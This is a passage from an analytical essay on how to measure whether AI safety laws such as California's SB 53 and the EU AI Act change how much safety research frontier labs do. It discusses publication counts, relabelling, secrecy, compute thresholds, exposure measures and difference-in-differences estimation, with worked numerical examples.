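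*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses 59 blog posts from OpenAI since 2016, 86 from Anthropic since 2021 and 233 publications from Google DeepMind since 2023, all taken from the labs' own websites. A language model classified each item by its title alone. The author concedes that a post on a company's front page differs from an entry in an index of papers. The confidence intervals for the three labs overlap or nearly do. The count missed posts that Anthropic publishes only on a separate alignment blog.

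OpenAI opened a similar blog in December 2025 and told the Future of Life Institute that it had accelerated its sharing of safety research in progress. SB 53 took effect within weeks. If a dataset includes the new blog, OpenAI's output may appear to jump because the company has a new place to publish, not because it did more research. Excluding the blog may miss work that would once have appeared elsewhere. To reduce both errors, a researcher can search every outlet, count each project once, and apply the same minimum standard throughout, such as a full description of methods and results.

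### Paperwork that the law orders

SB 53's safety frameworks and transparency reports often contain technical results, so a language model that sorts publications by title or abstract could easily class them as safety research. Covered developers publish more of these documents when the law takes effect simply because the law requires them.

In the invented example, covered developers went from 12 papers a quarter to 18 and comparison developers from 4 to 6. Suppose that someone now reads the covered developers' papers and finds that 2 of the 12 and 5 of the 18 were frameworks, model cards or similar documents, and that the comparison developers published none. Research papers then rose only from 10 to 13:

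$$(13 - 10) - (6 - 4) = 1$$

Three of the 4 extra papers in the original estimate were paperwork.

The researcher has to remove the same kinds of document from both periods. Developers wrote many of them voluntarily before any law required it, and Anthropic published the first version of its scaling policy in 2023. If the researcher removes only the documents that a law orders, the earlier voluntary ones stay in the count:

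$$(13 - 12) - (6 - 4) = -1$$

The law would then appear to have reduced safety research, only because the researcher changed the counting rule halfway through.

A reasonable list of exclusions would be:

- safety frameworks, their revisions and the published justifications for revising them
- transparency reports, model cards and system cards, including their summaries of risk assessments
- incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal use
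- audit reports, which Illinois will require from 2028
- the technical documentation, copyright policies and training-data summaries that the EU requires
- reports that respond to an investigation or a lawsuit
- product announcements, and blog posts that repeat a paper

Strauss and colleagues already left out system cards, product promotions and duplicate posts when they collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's research.

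The count should include research that a law prompted. Suppose a developer needs a better test of whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon, so it invents one to complete its risk assessment and publishes a paper on the method. That paper is the kind of effect the study is meant to measure. But if the developer describes the new test only in a system card, excluding the card omits real research. A second reader could list any new methods in the excluded documents, which would show roughly how much research the exclusion rule misses.

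### Evaluations and expert grades

Counting evaluations instead of papers has the same problem. The EU requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, so the count will rise at any provider that wasn't already evaluating its models. Much of this testing is routine. A developer can run the same automated tests on every model, and its total then depends mostly on how many models it releases.

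A raw count of evaluations also gives a standard quiz the same weight as a much more demanding test, such as training a model to be good at a dangerous task and then measuring how capable it becomes. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had done this for biological and cyber capabilities with an open-weight model, but not for GPT-5.5. Because it was not releasing GPT-5.5's weights, it considered a version without the usual refusals adequate for testing misuse.

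Expert grades consider the quality of safety research, but they also cover much else. For the Future of Life Institute's index, seven experts graded nine companies in six domains, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The experts chose their own weights within each domain, and the overall score is the average of the six domain scores. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

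Only one of the 37 indicators covers a company's published technical safety research, while an entire domain covers its safety framework. If a company with no framework wrote one to comply with SB 53 and raised its grade in that domain from F to C, its overall score would rise by a third of a point on a scale where an A is worth 4, even if its researchers did nothing new. This worry is realistic because the institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

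The grading also changes over time. The summer 2026 edition added two indicators and a new reviewer, and for the first time gave the panel a summary of what the American state laws require. Grades are useful for judging a company's overall safety practices at a given moment, but they are a poor way to detect a change in its research.

### Old work under a new label

A developer can also create a false increase by describing its existing research differently, and removing the paperwork does not correct for this. A paper on getting a model to follow instructions more reliably could be presented as product improvement or as alignment research. A law that makes safety work look good, or a minimum on safety spending like the one in SB 27, would give the developer a reason to present it as alignment research.

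Classifiers that read only titles and abstracts are especially vulnerable to this, because they rely on how authors present their work, which is the easiest thing for a developer to change. Silva used such a classifier in two stages. The first marked 3,172 papers as possible safety research, and the second scored how central the safety concern was to each, which left 2,182. To test the labels, a different language model repeated both stages on a sample. The two models agreed in 85 percent of cases on whether a paper's concern with safety or ethics was central enough to keep it, but much of that agreement could have arisen by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46. A human reviewer sided with the original model in 29 of 34 disagreements, so the labels are still useful.

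A steady classification error does limited harm, because much of it cancels out when the researcher subtracts one period from the other. But relabelling that starts with the law, and only at covered developers, stays in the estimate and is indistinguishable in the data from a real increase in safety research.

People who want to limit capabilities research face this problem in reverse. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition meant to still work if companies reframe their work to avoid the label. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research. The equivalent rule for a study of safety mandates is to leave doubtful papers out of the safety count, both before and after the law.

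A strict rule for what counts as safety research can exclude legitimate work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) points out that legitimate safety research can also advance capabilities. The researcher can therefore calculate the estimate with and without the doubtful papers. If an effect appears only when those papers are included, relabelling is a likely explanation, though real growth in research that serves both purposes would produce the same pattern.

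As a further precaution, the researcher can write the definition of safety research and test it on papers published before the law, and look at later ones only afterward. The people applying the definition can also read each paper's methods and results with the developer's name, the date and the introduction removed. Reading papers this way is slow, but feasible for the few hundred that large developers publish.

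### How secrecy raises the safety share

Unlike the number of safety papers, the share of a developer's papers that are about safety does not rise just because the developer grows. But the share depends just as much on how much of its other research the developer publishes, and developers have commercial reasons to keep that research private.

Take an invented lab that publishes 12 safety papers and 28 capabilities papers in a quarter. Its safety share is 30 percent. The next quarter it decides that 12 of its capabilities papers would help competitors and keeps them private. It still publishes 12 safety papers, but now beside only 16 others:

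$$\frac{12}{12 + 28} = 30\% \qquad\qquad \frac{12}{12 + 16} \approx 43\%$$

If the share at comparison developers stayed constant, a difference-in-differences study would report that the law raised the safety share by 13 percentage points, even though the lab did no new safety work.

Strauss and colleagues found some evidence of a broad fall in published research between 2023 and 2024, steepest at Google DeepMind. They cite reports that DeepMind may be withholding research for competitive reasons, and note that it has changed from a pure research lab into the developer of the Gemini models. Both explanations predate SB 53. The largest developers probably have the most to lose by publishing, so the safety share of their published research could rise faster than other developers' even without a law, which would violate the parallel-trends assumption.

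The share can also mislead by falling when safety research grows. Anthropic's share fell in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, but its publications on the Future of Life Institute's list, which defines safety differently, rose from 7 in 2023 to 20 in 2025.

Readers of that count raised a more basic objection, that labs publish very little of the research that improves their best models, so safety's share of their publications can't show how they divide their effort. Google DeepMind looks less focused on safety partly because it publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to language models, which it has less reason to hide. Removing that work would make the comparison fairer but would not recover the missing capabilities research, which the objectors said would require data that the labs do not publish.

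The objection is very strong against the share but weaker against a count of safety papers, which does not depend on how much capabilities research a lab reveals. But a lab can also withhold safety research. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have economic reasons not to investigate or publicise findings that could hurt their sales or their treatment by regulators. After SB 53, a paper showing that a company's model can evade monitoring may draw attention from the attorney general as well as from other researchers. Publications could then fall while research grew. A law could also prompt a company to release old internal studies, so publications could rise before research did, or without any rise in research. Disclosure rules sometimes change what firms do as well as what they reveal, and a count of papers cannot separate these effects.

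### What data from inside the companies would add

Researchers could measure safety work that companies keep secret with three kinds of internal records: a list of research projects that includes unpublished ones, the number of people on each team, and a log of how the company's computers were used. Outsiders currently have only fragments of these records.

The Future of Life Institute asked nine companies how many full-time technical staff their safety teams have. Five returned the survey, and only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number ("10+"). OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving their sizes.

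The columnist Parmy Olson made a rough outside estimate of safety staff for Bloomberg (Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*). *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, puts it at about 373 of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. It notes that "safety role" is left undefined, so the figure could include anything from alignment research to content moderation. The estimate also covers only one point in time, after SB 53 took effect. Some other outside estimates infer staff numbers partly from what a lab publishes, so they can't independently check a count of publications.

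Job advertisements are a more promising public source. The research group Epoch AI sorted open positions at leading labs by role and found that sales and related jobs had grown from 17 to 31 percent of openings at Anthropic within a year, and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI. A researcher could count safety positions the same way each quarter, including at comparison developers, if old advertisements survive in archives. But an opening may go unfilled, and resignations from a safety team would also produce more advertisements.

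Data on computing power are scarcer still. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that safety work had used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). There is no matching figure from before the law and none from a comparison developer, so a difference-in-differences calculation can't use this estimate. Other figures in circulation are not measurements. Gan, for example, assumes a 5 percent safety share in a model of how a lab should divide its compute.

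The wording of a compute figure also matters. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured *to date* to aligning superintelligent AI over four years. That amount is fixed, so it becomes a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company adds compute, even if OpenAI keeps its promise.

More data on compute may become available. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log the purpose and chip-hours of every computing job. They argue that companies could game a basic version of this system, but that further auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. That would be accurate enough to detect the large shift in their example, in which capabilities research falls from 66 to 20 percent of a company's compute. It may be too coarse to detect a change in safety work if that work uses only a few percent of the total.

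Outside checks would make such figures more credible. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams, and have them monitor measures like these. A study of a law would need the same figures from comparison developers and from the years before the law. Staff numbers are the most likely to be available, because employers normally keep payroll records, whereas few companies probably labelled their computing jobs as safety or capabilities when they ran them. Even with complete records, someone would have to decide which projects count as safety research.

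### A primary outcome and two checks

The most defensible primary outcome at present is the number of safety papers a developer publishes, with credit divided by authorship and every document on the exclusion list removed. The definition of safety should cover only the dangers the law addresses, and the same people should apply it to both groups in all years. Each paper should be dated by its first public appearance. These data exist for both covered and comparison developers, go back to before the laws, and do not change when a lab hides its capabilities research. Quarterly counts may be too erratic, because even Anthropic averaged only 5 papers a quarter in 2025 on the Future of Life Institute's list. Half-yearly counts may work better.

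As a first check, the researcher should report the safety share alongside separate counts of safety papers and other papers. An increase in the share supports the main result if it comes from more safety papers. If it comes from fewer other papers, as at the invented lab whose share rose from 30 to 43 percent, secrecy is the more likely cause.

The second check is to count the people doing safety research, using payroll records if developers will share them and otherwise job advertisements and the names on papers. Author names are the weakest source, because relabelling a paper as safety research also causes its authors to be counted as safety researchers. If a covered developer publishes 4 more papers a quarter with the same number of safety staff, it may be releasing old work or splitting projects into smaller papers. Its researchers may also be getting more done with AI, so a flat headcount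 is a reason to read the new papers closely rather than dismiss them.

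## Deciding how exposed each developer is

The invented example specifies which five developers are covered. In a real study, the researcher has to classify developers by a legal threshold, where they sell, what they have signed, or how much they would have to change to comply. These measures often give different results. xAI, for instance, looks highly exposed because it has trained one of the largest models on record and has a thin safety framework, but less exposed because it signed only one of the three chapters of the EU's code of practice.

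### Compute, revenue and European sales

The simplest measure is whether a developer's largest training run exceeds the law's compute threshold, since the law applies the same test. Around mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 models from 12 developers above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Only two had estimates above the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI calls the second estimate speculative and gives a range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so Claude Opus 4 could be above or below the threshold. Epoch AI gave no estimate for several leading models from OpenAI and Google.

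The state laws' other test, revenue above 500 million dollars, is easy to apply to Google or Meta, whose published, audited accounts show revenue many times that amount. It is harder to apply to start-ups, because their accounts are mostly private. Start-ups also often quote annualised revenue, the latest month multiplied by twelve, whereas the laws use revenue from the preceding calendar year. If a start-up's monthly revenue rose steadily from 10 million dollars in January to 65 million in December, its annualised revenue would be 780 million, but its revenue for the year would be 450 million, below the threshold.

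For the EU Act, a researcher could measure exposure by the share of a developer's sales that comes from the EU. This share reflects what a developer would give up by leaving the EU market. A developer with few European customers would lose little revenue by leaving and may have good reason to, because fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover. A company that makes 2 percent of its sales in Europe could owe more than its entire European revenue. But the share is a poor measure of how strongly the Act binds a developer that stays, because a company with a handful of European customers has the same duties as one with millions. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, adds that the Act may cover even models that a company never releases to the public.

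### Signing the EU code is a choice

The public list of signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a poor treatment variable. The code came out in July 2025, three weeks before the AI Act's duties for new models began, and signing it is voluntary. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, which gives them less paperwork and more legal certainty. The page lists 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which signed only the chapter on safety and security.

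Signing the Code changes how a developer proves compliance, but the Act applies either way. Meta refused to sign and still has to comply, as Kroet points out in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Many of the signatories probably have no systemic-risk duties, since only four of the 21 (Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI) have a model on Epoch AI's list of those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

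The more serious problem is that companies choose whether to sign, for reasons related to their safety work. Signing is easy for a developer that already does most of what the code requires, so the signatories may be the companies that the Act changes least. A developer that was going to expand its safety research anyway might also sign, and the growth would then look like an effect of signing. Meta declined to sign, saying that the code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Google also had concerns about innovation, but signed.

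Changes in developers' scores on the Future of Life Institute's index don't match which developers signed. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Meta rose from 1.10 to 1.32 and from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from 1.17 to 0.65 and from fourth place to seventh. Mistral, a full signatory, entered the index in last place with 0.33. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports Mistral's objection that the index penalises open models such as its own.

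A researcher could nonetheless compare the change in score between signatories and others, using the eight companies in both editions. The estimate would depend almost entirely on how the researcher classified xAI, which signed only one chapter. Signing appears to raise a company's score by 0.01 points if xAI counts as a signatory and by 0.20 points if it doesn't.

The comparison has other problems. The earlier edition includes evidence up to November 2025, after these companies had decided whether to sign the code, so it doesn't provide a true baseline. Signing the code and answering the institute's survey are also both indicators in the index. Meta answered the survey for the summer edition but not the previous one, while xAI answered for the previous edition but not the summer one. Those changes alone would push Meta's score up and xAI's down.

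A company that refuses the code may also still have made safety commitments. In September 2026, Meta and xAI joined Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI in a White House pledge on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

### The compliance gap

A developer that already does everything a law requires has nothing to change, however large its models are. The *compliance gap* accounts for this by measuring how far a developer's practices before the law fell short of its requirements. If a law raises safety research by forcing developers to do new things, those with the largest gaps should respond most.

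The nonprofit SaferAI has come closest to measuring the gap. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0 percent on a criterion it does not mention and 100 percent if it meets the highest possible standard. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Meta got 21, Google DeepMind 20, xAI and NVIDIA 16 each, and Cohere came last with 8. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent. Measured against that score, Anthropic's gap is 20 points and xAI's is 38.

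These scores measure how far each company falls short of good practice, which is different from how far it falls short of the law. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework and follow it, and a vague framework scoring 10 percent might be enough to comply. The gap between current practice and the law could therefore be close to zero for all 12 scored companies, and large only for companies with no framework. Stelling and colleagues name several of these, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), which had promised frameworks at a summit in Seoul in 2024 but had not published them. They also note that their criteria resemble parts of the EU code, so the scores fit the European duties better than the Californian ones.

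A company's practice can also differ from its framework. xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. The ratings site AI Lab Watch, which looks at practice more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5, whereas SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead. Meta's gap is therefore average by SaferAI's ratings and very large by AI Lab Watch's. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that it ranked third with 24 percent.

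A researcher could measure exposure to the European duties more exactly by counting the safety and security measures in the code of practice that each company had not yet adopted. The counts could come from *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which compared leading companies' practices and commitments with the measures in the code's third draft. It was published in July 2025, just before the duties applied.

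### Why exposure should predate the bill

Any measure of exposure should use data from before developers knew about the bill, because later data may partly reflect the law's effects. Suppose a developer with no framework hears about a bill, hires a safety team and publishes a good framework before the law applies. A researcher who measures the gap on the law's first day would record this developer as barely exposed, although it may have responded more than any other. If several developers did the same, the law would appear to have its largest effects on the developers it required to change least.

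SaferAI's scores have this weakness because they date from December 2025, eleven months after SB 53 was introduced, and some companies had revised their frameworks in between. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds that the final August 2025 version left out, so its gap may have widened while the bill was pending. A researcher could fix this by applying the same 65 criteria to whatever each company had published by the end of 2024.

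Exposure based on compute is harder to measure with data from before the bill. SB 53 was introduced in January 2025, and Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates at more than 10^26 FLOP, came out a month later, so no developer would have counted as covered when the bill was introduced. The researcher therefore has to predict from older data which developers would cross 10^26 FLOP, and the compute data available at the time are little help. The table gives each developer's largest model released by the end of 2024, among models with a compute estimate from Epoch AI.

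| Developer | Largest estimated model by end of 2024 (10^25 FLOP) | SaferAI framework score | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 5.0 | 20% | Signed |
| OpenAI | 3.8 | 33% | Signed |
| Meta | 3.8 | 21% | Declined |
| Anthropic | 3.6 | 34% | Signed |
| Z.ai | 3.6 | No framework | No public stance |
| xAI | 3.0 | 16% | One chapter |
| ByteDance | 2.5 | Not scored | Not on the list |
| Mistral | 2.1 | No framework | Signed |
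| NVIDIA | 1.8 | 16% | Not on the list |

All nine compute estimates lie within a factor of three of one another, and many are rough. A researcher could not have predicted from compute alone that xAI would cross the threshold first or that Mistral would not cross it. Adding 2024 revenue helps, because it shows which companies were likely to meet the law's second test and could pay for a much larger training run, but the prediction will still be wrong for some developers.

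### Usable contrasts

The first candidate for a comparison group is developers whose largest models fall between the European and American compute thresholds, so that they face the EU's systemic-risk duties but not SB 53. In Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, this group included Mistral, NVIDIA, Z.ai, ByteDance, Huawei and Meta. Comparing them with xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which also train large models, would show what SB 53 adds to the EU's rules.

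Developers in the comparison group may later come under the rules. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was still in training at an estimated 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP when Epoch AI compiled the list. In its 2026 framework, Meta commits to assessing catastrophic risks from its internal use of frontier models and to giving the authorities summaries where appropriate. SB 53 requires nearly the same of large frontier developers, so Meta probably expects the law to cover it.

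A second possibility is to compare frontier developers on either side of the revenue line. In theory this is the cleanest contrast, because they would have similar models but different duties. However, there may be almost no developers below the line. Few companies can pay for a 10^26 training run without either large sales or a rich parent company, whose revenue also counts. Even xAI shares an owner with the social network X. Any frontier developer below the line would still have SB 53's lighter duties, so the comparison would show only the added effect of the heavier ones.

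Measuring exposure by the compliance gap allows a comparison among large, well-known companies. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have the best framework scores, would form the small-gap group, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI would form the large-gap group. All five compete for the same researchers and customers, so a boom in the field should affect them more evenly than it would affect Google and a start-up. But the comparison misses any effect of the law that the two groups share. If SB 53 led all five to publish 3 more papers a quarter, the estimated effect would be zero.

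### Unknown compute and the cost of wrong labels

Many developers do not disclose their compute or the figures needed to calculate it, so researchers have to estimate it from outside. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave Amazon, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

Epoch AI calculates a model's training compute from its size and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. When it lacks those figures, it estimates compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score using models with known compute, then reads off the compute that matches the unknown model's score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks. To check the method, Epoch AI hid the true compute of several models and estimated it from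 their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

An error of that size can put a model near a threshold on the wrong side of it. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below the European threshold, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25. When Epoch AI held out Meta's whole Llama-3 family at once, the method also estimated 2.0 × 10^25 for a model that actually took 6.3 × 10^24. The largest error was for DeepSeek-v2, whose training compute the method overestimated by a factor of 4.6. These mistakes may not be random, since one would expect overestimates for developers that get unusually good results from little compute. Those developers are the most likely to be wrongly labelled as covered.

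Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it believes are below that threshold but could not rule out. Fewer developers than models are in doubt, because only a developer's largest model matters. Anthropic has five models on the list, so a mistake about one of them would not change its classification. Mistral's largest model, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, would fall just below the threshold if the true figure were 2.2 times smaller. The EU Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, which would settle such cases for Europe.

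The invented example shows what wrong labels cost. Covered developers added 6 papers a quarter once the law applied and comparison developers added 2, for an effect of 4. Now suppose the researcher swaps two labels by mistake. One of the five "covered" developers is not in fact covered, and one of the 15 "comparison" developers is. If each behaves like the average of its true group, the two groups' average changes become

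$$\frac{4 \times 6 + 1 \times 2}{5} = 5.2 \qquad\qquad \frac{14 \times 2 + 1 \times 6}{15} \approx 2.27$$

and the estimate is 5.2 − 2.27, or about 2.9. Two wrong labels out of 20 have removed more than a quarter of the effect. In general, if $a$ is the share of the "covered" group that the law does not bind and $b$ is the share of the "comparison" group that it does,

$$\text{estimate} = \text{true effect} \times (1 - a - b)$$

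$$4 \times \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{5} - \tfrac{1}{15}\right) \approx 2.9$$

The mistake in the small group distorts the estimate three times as much as the one in the large group, so a researcher with limited time should check the covered developers first. Dividing the estimate by $1 - a - b$ recovers the true effect if the error rates $a$ and $b$ are known and mislabelled developers are typical of their true group. But the error rates are usually unknown, and developers close to a threshold are often atypical. It is safer to repeat the calculation under every plausible set of labels and report the range, or to leave out the doubtful developers and say so.

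### Exposure as an amount

Under a yes-or-no label, Anthropic and xAI count as equally exposed to SB 53, although their framework scores suggest that xAI has further to go. Measuring exposure by the size of each developer's compliance gap captures that difference. It also makes a study possible when a law covers every developer. *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna, 2021) gives the example of David Card's study of a rise in the US federal minimum wage. The rise applied in every state, so Card used the share of each state's teenagers who earned less than the new minimum before the rise. States with many such teenagers had more to change, much like developers with large compliance gaps.

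Let $D$ be a developer's exposure, with $D = 0$ for any developer the law does not cover. A small lab with no safety framework has an exposure of zero, however bad its practices are, because nothing obliges it to change them. Let $\Delta Y$ be the change in a developer's safety papers. The effect of exposure $d$ on the developers that have it is

$$ATT(d \mid d) = E[\Delta Y \mid D = d] - E[\Delta Y \mid D = 0]$$

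Estimating the law's effect at each level of exposure needs only the usual parallel-trends assumption, applied to each level separately. Suppose two of the five covered developers in the invented example have a gap of 20 points and add 3 papers a quarter, while the other three have a gap of 40 points and add 8. The average increase across the five is still 6. Comparison developers add 2, so the law's effect is 1 paper a quarter at the small-gap developers and 6 at the large-gap ones.

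It is tempting to conclude that 20 extra points of gap cause 5 extra papers. But developers with large gaps differ from the others in more than their gaps. They might have responded more strongly to any law, perhaps because they had money to spare and had simply never hired a safety team. Suppose that with a gap of only 20 points, the law would still have led them to publish 4 extra papers. Then the difference between the two effects splits into two parts:

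$$6 - 1 = (6 - 4) + (4 - 1)$$

The larger gap causes only 2 of the 5 papers. The other 3 come from differences between the companies, which Callaway and colleagues call selection bias. To rule it out they need a stronger assumption, *strong parallel trends*:

$$E[Y_2(d) - Y_1(0)] = E[Y_2(d) - Y_1(0) \mid D = d] \quad \text{for every } d$$

Here $Y_2(d)$ is a developer's output under the law if its exposure is $d$, and $Y_1(0)$ is its output before the law. The assumption is that developers with a given exposure change by the same average amount as all developers would have changed if they had that exposure. Ordinary parallel trends is only about what would have happened without the law, while this stronger version is also about how companies respond to it. We can't test that part with earlier data, because no developer was exposed before the law. I find the assumption hard to accept when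 exposure is measured by compliance gaps. A company with a large gap has usually chosen to spend little on safety, and that attitude probably affects how it responds to a mandate.

Researchers usually replace the yes-or-no variable in the standard regression with exposure, which gives one number for the effect of each extra point. In the invented example, that number is 0.14 papers, which implies an effect of 2.8 papers at a gap of 20 points and 5.6 at a gap of 40. The actual effects are 1 and 6, so the straight line hides how little the law did where the gap was small. Callaway and colleagues also show that, even under strong parallel trends, the regression typically gives too much weight to exposures near the average and too little to the extremes. With so few covered developers, reporting the effect separately for small and large gaps is simpler and more informative.

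### Developers that cross the line or stop short of it

Exposure labels from 2024 go out of date quickly as more models cross the compute thresholds. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 103 and 306 above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that, in April 2026, tens of models were set to pass the European threshold within months and the Commission had not committed to raising it. By December, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, estimated that leading models were at roughly 10^27 FLOP,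 according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

These are counts of models, and the number of developers will grow more slowly. Still, some comparison developers will come under the laws during any study that lasts more than a year or two. Moving them into the covered group when they cross the threshold would bias the estimate. Developers tend to cross just after a burst of growth, so the estimated effect of the law would include some of that growth.

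Keeping the original labels avoids this but makes the estimate too small. If 3 of the 15 invented comparison developers come under the law and respond as fully as the first five did, the estimate falls from 4 to 4 × (1 − 3/15) = 3.2. In this case the researcher can see which developers have come under the law, so dividing 3.2 by 0.8 recovers the 4. That correction assumes the newcomers respond as strongly as the original five, which may be wrong if they are smaller or have had longer to prepare.

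A threshold relative to the largest training run would cover a more stable number of models than a fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that 14 to 16 models a year will fall within a factor of ten of the largest run to date between 2025 and 2028. No state or European law in force uses such a rule, but a researcher could use it as a second measure of exposure, to check whether the results depend on which developers crossed a fixed threshold in a given year.

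Some developers may also stay below a threshold on purpose. A company that stops a training run at 9 × 10^25 FLOP to avoid SB 53 has changed its behaviour because of the law, so it makes a bad comparison developer even though the law does not bind it. The comparison is worse if the company spent the money it saved on compute on research. Researchers usually exclude developers close to the threshold, but compute estimates are so rough that the excluded range would have to be wide. Excluding everything within a factor of 2.2 of the American threshold would remove models between about 4.5 × 10^25 and 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Of the models with estimates on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, only Grok-3 would remain above the threshold, leaving xAI as the only covered developer. Newer and larger models should be easier to classify, but they came out after the bill, when developers already knew the threshold.

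## Choosing the comparison group and testing its trend

After deciding which developers count as covered, the researcher needs a comparison group to estimate what the covered developers would have done without the law. No available group matches Anthropic, OpenAI or Google in size and growth. The realistic candidates are smaller developers, Chinese developers, universities, and the covered companies' own research on subjects outside the law.

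### Four candidate groups

Smaller American and European developers sell similar products to the covered companies and recruit from the same pool of researchers, so a funding boom or a surge of interest in safety work affects both groups. But the smaller developers publish very little safety research, and Mistral has none on the Future of Life Institute's list. A researcher can learn almost nothing from counts at or near zero about how many papers Anthropic would have added without SB 53. Small developers also depend on their next round of investment, so their research can collapse in a bad year for reasons that would barely affect Google.

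Chinese developers such as Z.ai and ByteDance are closer in scale, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai together have only three publications on the institute's list for 2023 to 2025. American limits on chip exports and China's rules for AI services also affect these companies and American labs differently. And a company in Beijing that sells to Californians is not exempt from SB 53.

Universities publish far more, and records of their work go back many years. They don't train models with anywhere near 10^26 operations, so SB 53 does not bind them. It is less clear whether the EU AI Act does. Wernick and Meding (2026) argue in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* that the Act's research exemptions are narrower than most researchers assume. One exemption covers models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, but it doesn't mention publishing them.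 Uploading a model to GitHub or Hugging Face, as the big AI conferences encourage, could count as placing it on the market even if the download is free. The university might then have the same duties as a company.

There are good reasons to think the Act doesn't cover most university labs. Making a model available on the market has to be part of a commercial activity, which few university labs engage in, and EU law protects the freedom of science. Wernick and Meding respond that "commercial" must have a broad meaning here, since many of the systems the Act regulates belong to public bodies, and that the exemptions meant to protect science don't cover releasing models. They concede that regulators are unlikely to prioritize universities for enforcement, but expect university lawyers to be cautious.

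This probably biases a count of safety papers only slightly, because the dispute is about releasing models. It would bias a count of released models or code more. If legal caution cut the comparison group's growth from 2 papers to 1, the estimate in the invented example would rise from 4 to 5 with no change at the covered companies. A more ordinary problem is that academic output follows grants, student numbers and conference deadlines. Comparing the same half of each year accounts for the deadlines but not the grants.

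The remaining candidate is the covered companies' own research on topics outside the law. SB 53 is about catastrophic risks, so a lab's papers on false answers, for example, might show how its safety research would have grown without the law. Both kinds of paper share a budget and go through the same internal review. But the same people can often write either kind, so a law that moves them to work on catastrophic risks also takes them away from the comparison topics.

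Each possible comparison group has a different weakness, so a researcher can estimate the effect with several and check whether the estimates agree. If the comparison with small developers gives 4 extra papers and the comparison with universities gives 1, at least one of those groups would not have followed the same trend as the covered companies without the rules.

### Papers or percent

Even with a good comparison group, the estimate depends on the scale. The invented effect of 4 papers disappears on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal percentages, because both groups grew by exactly half:

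$$(\ln 18 - \ln 12) - (\ln 6 - \ln 4) = \ln 1.5 - \ln 1.5 = 0$$

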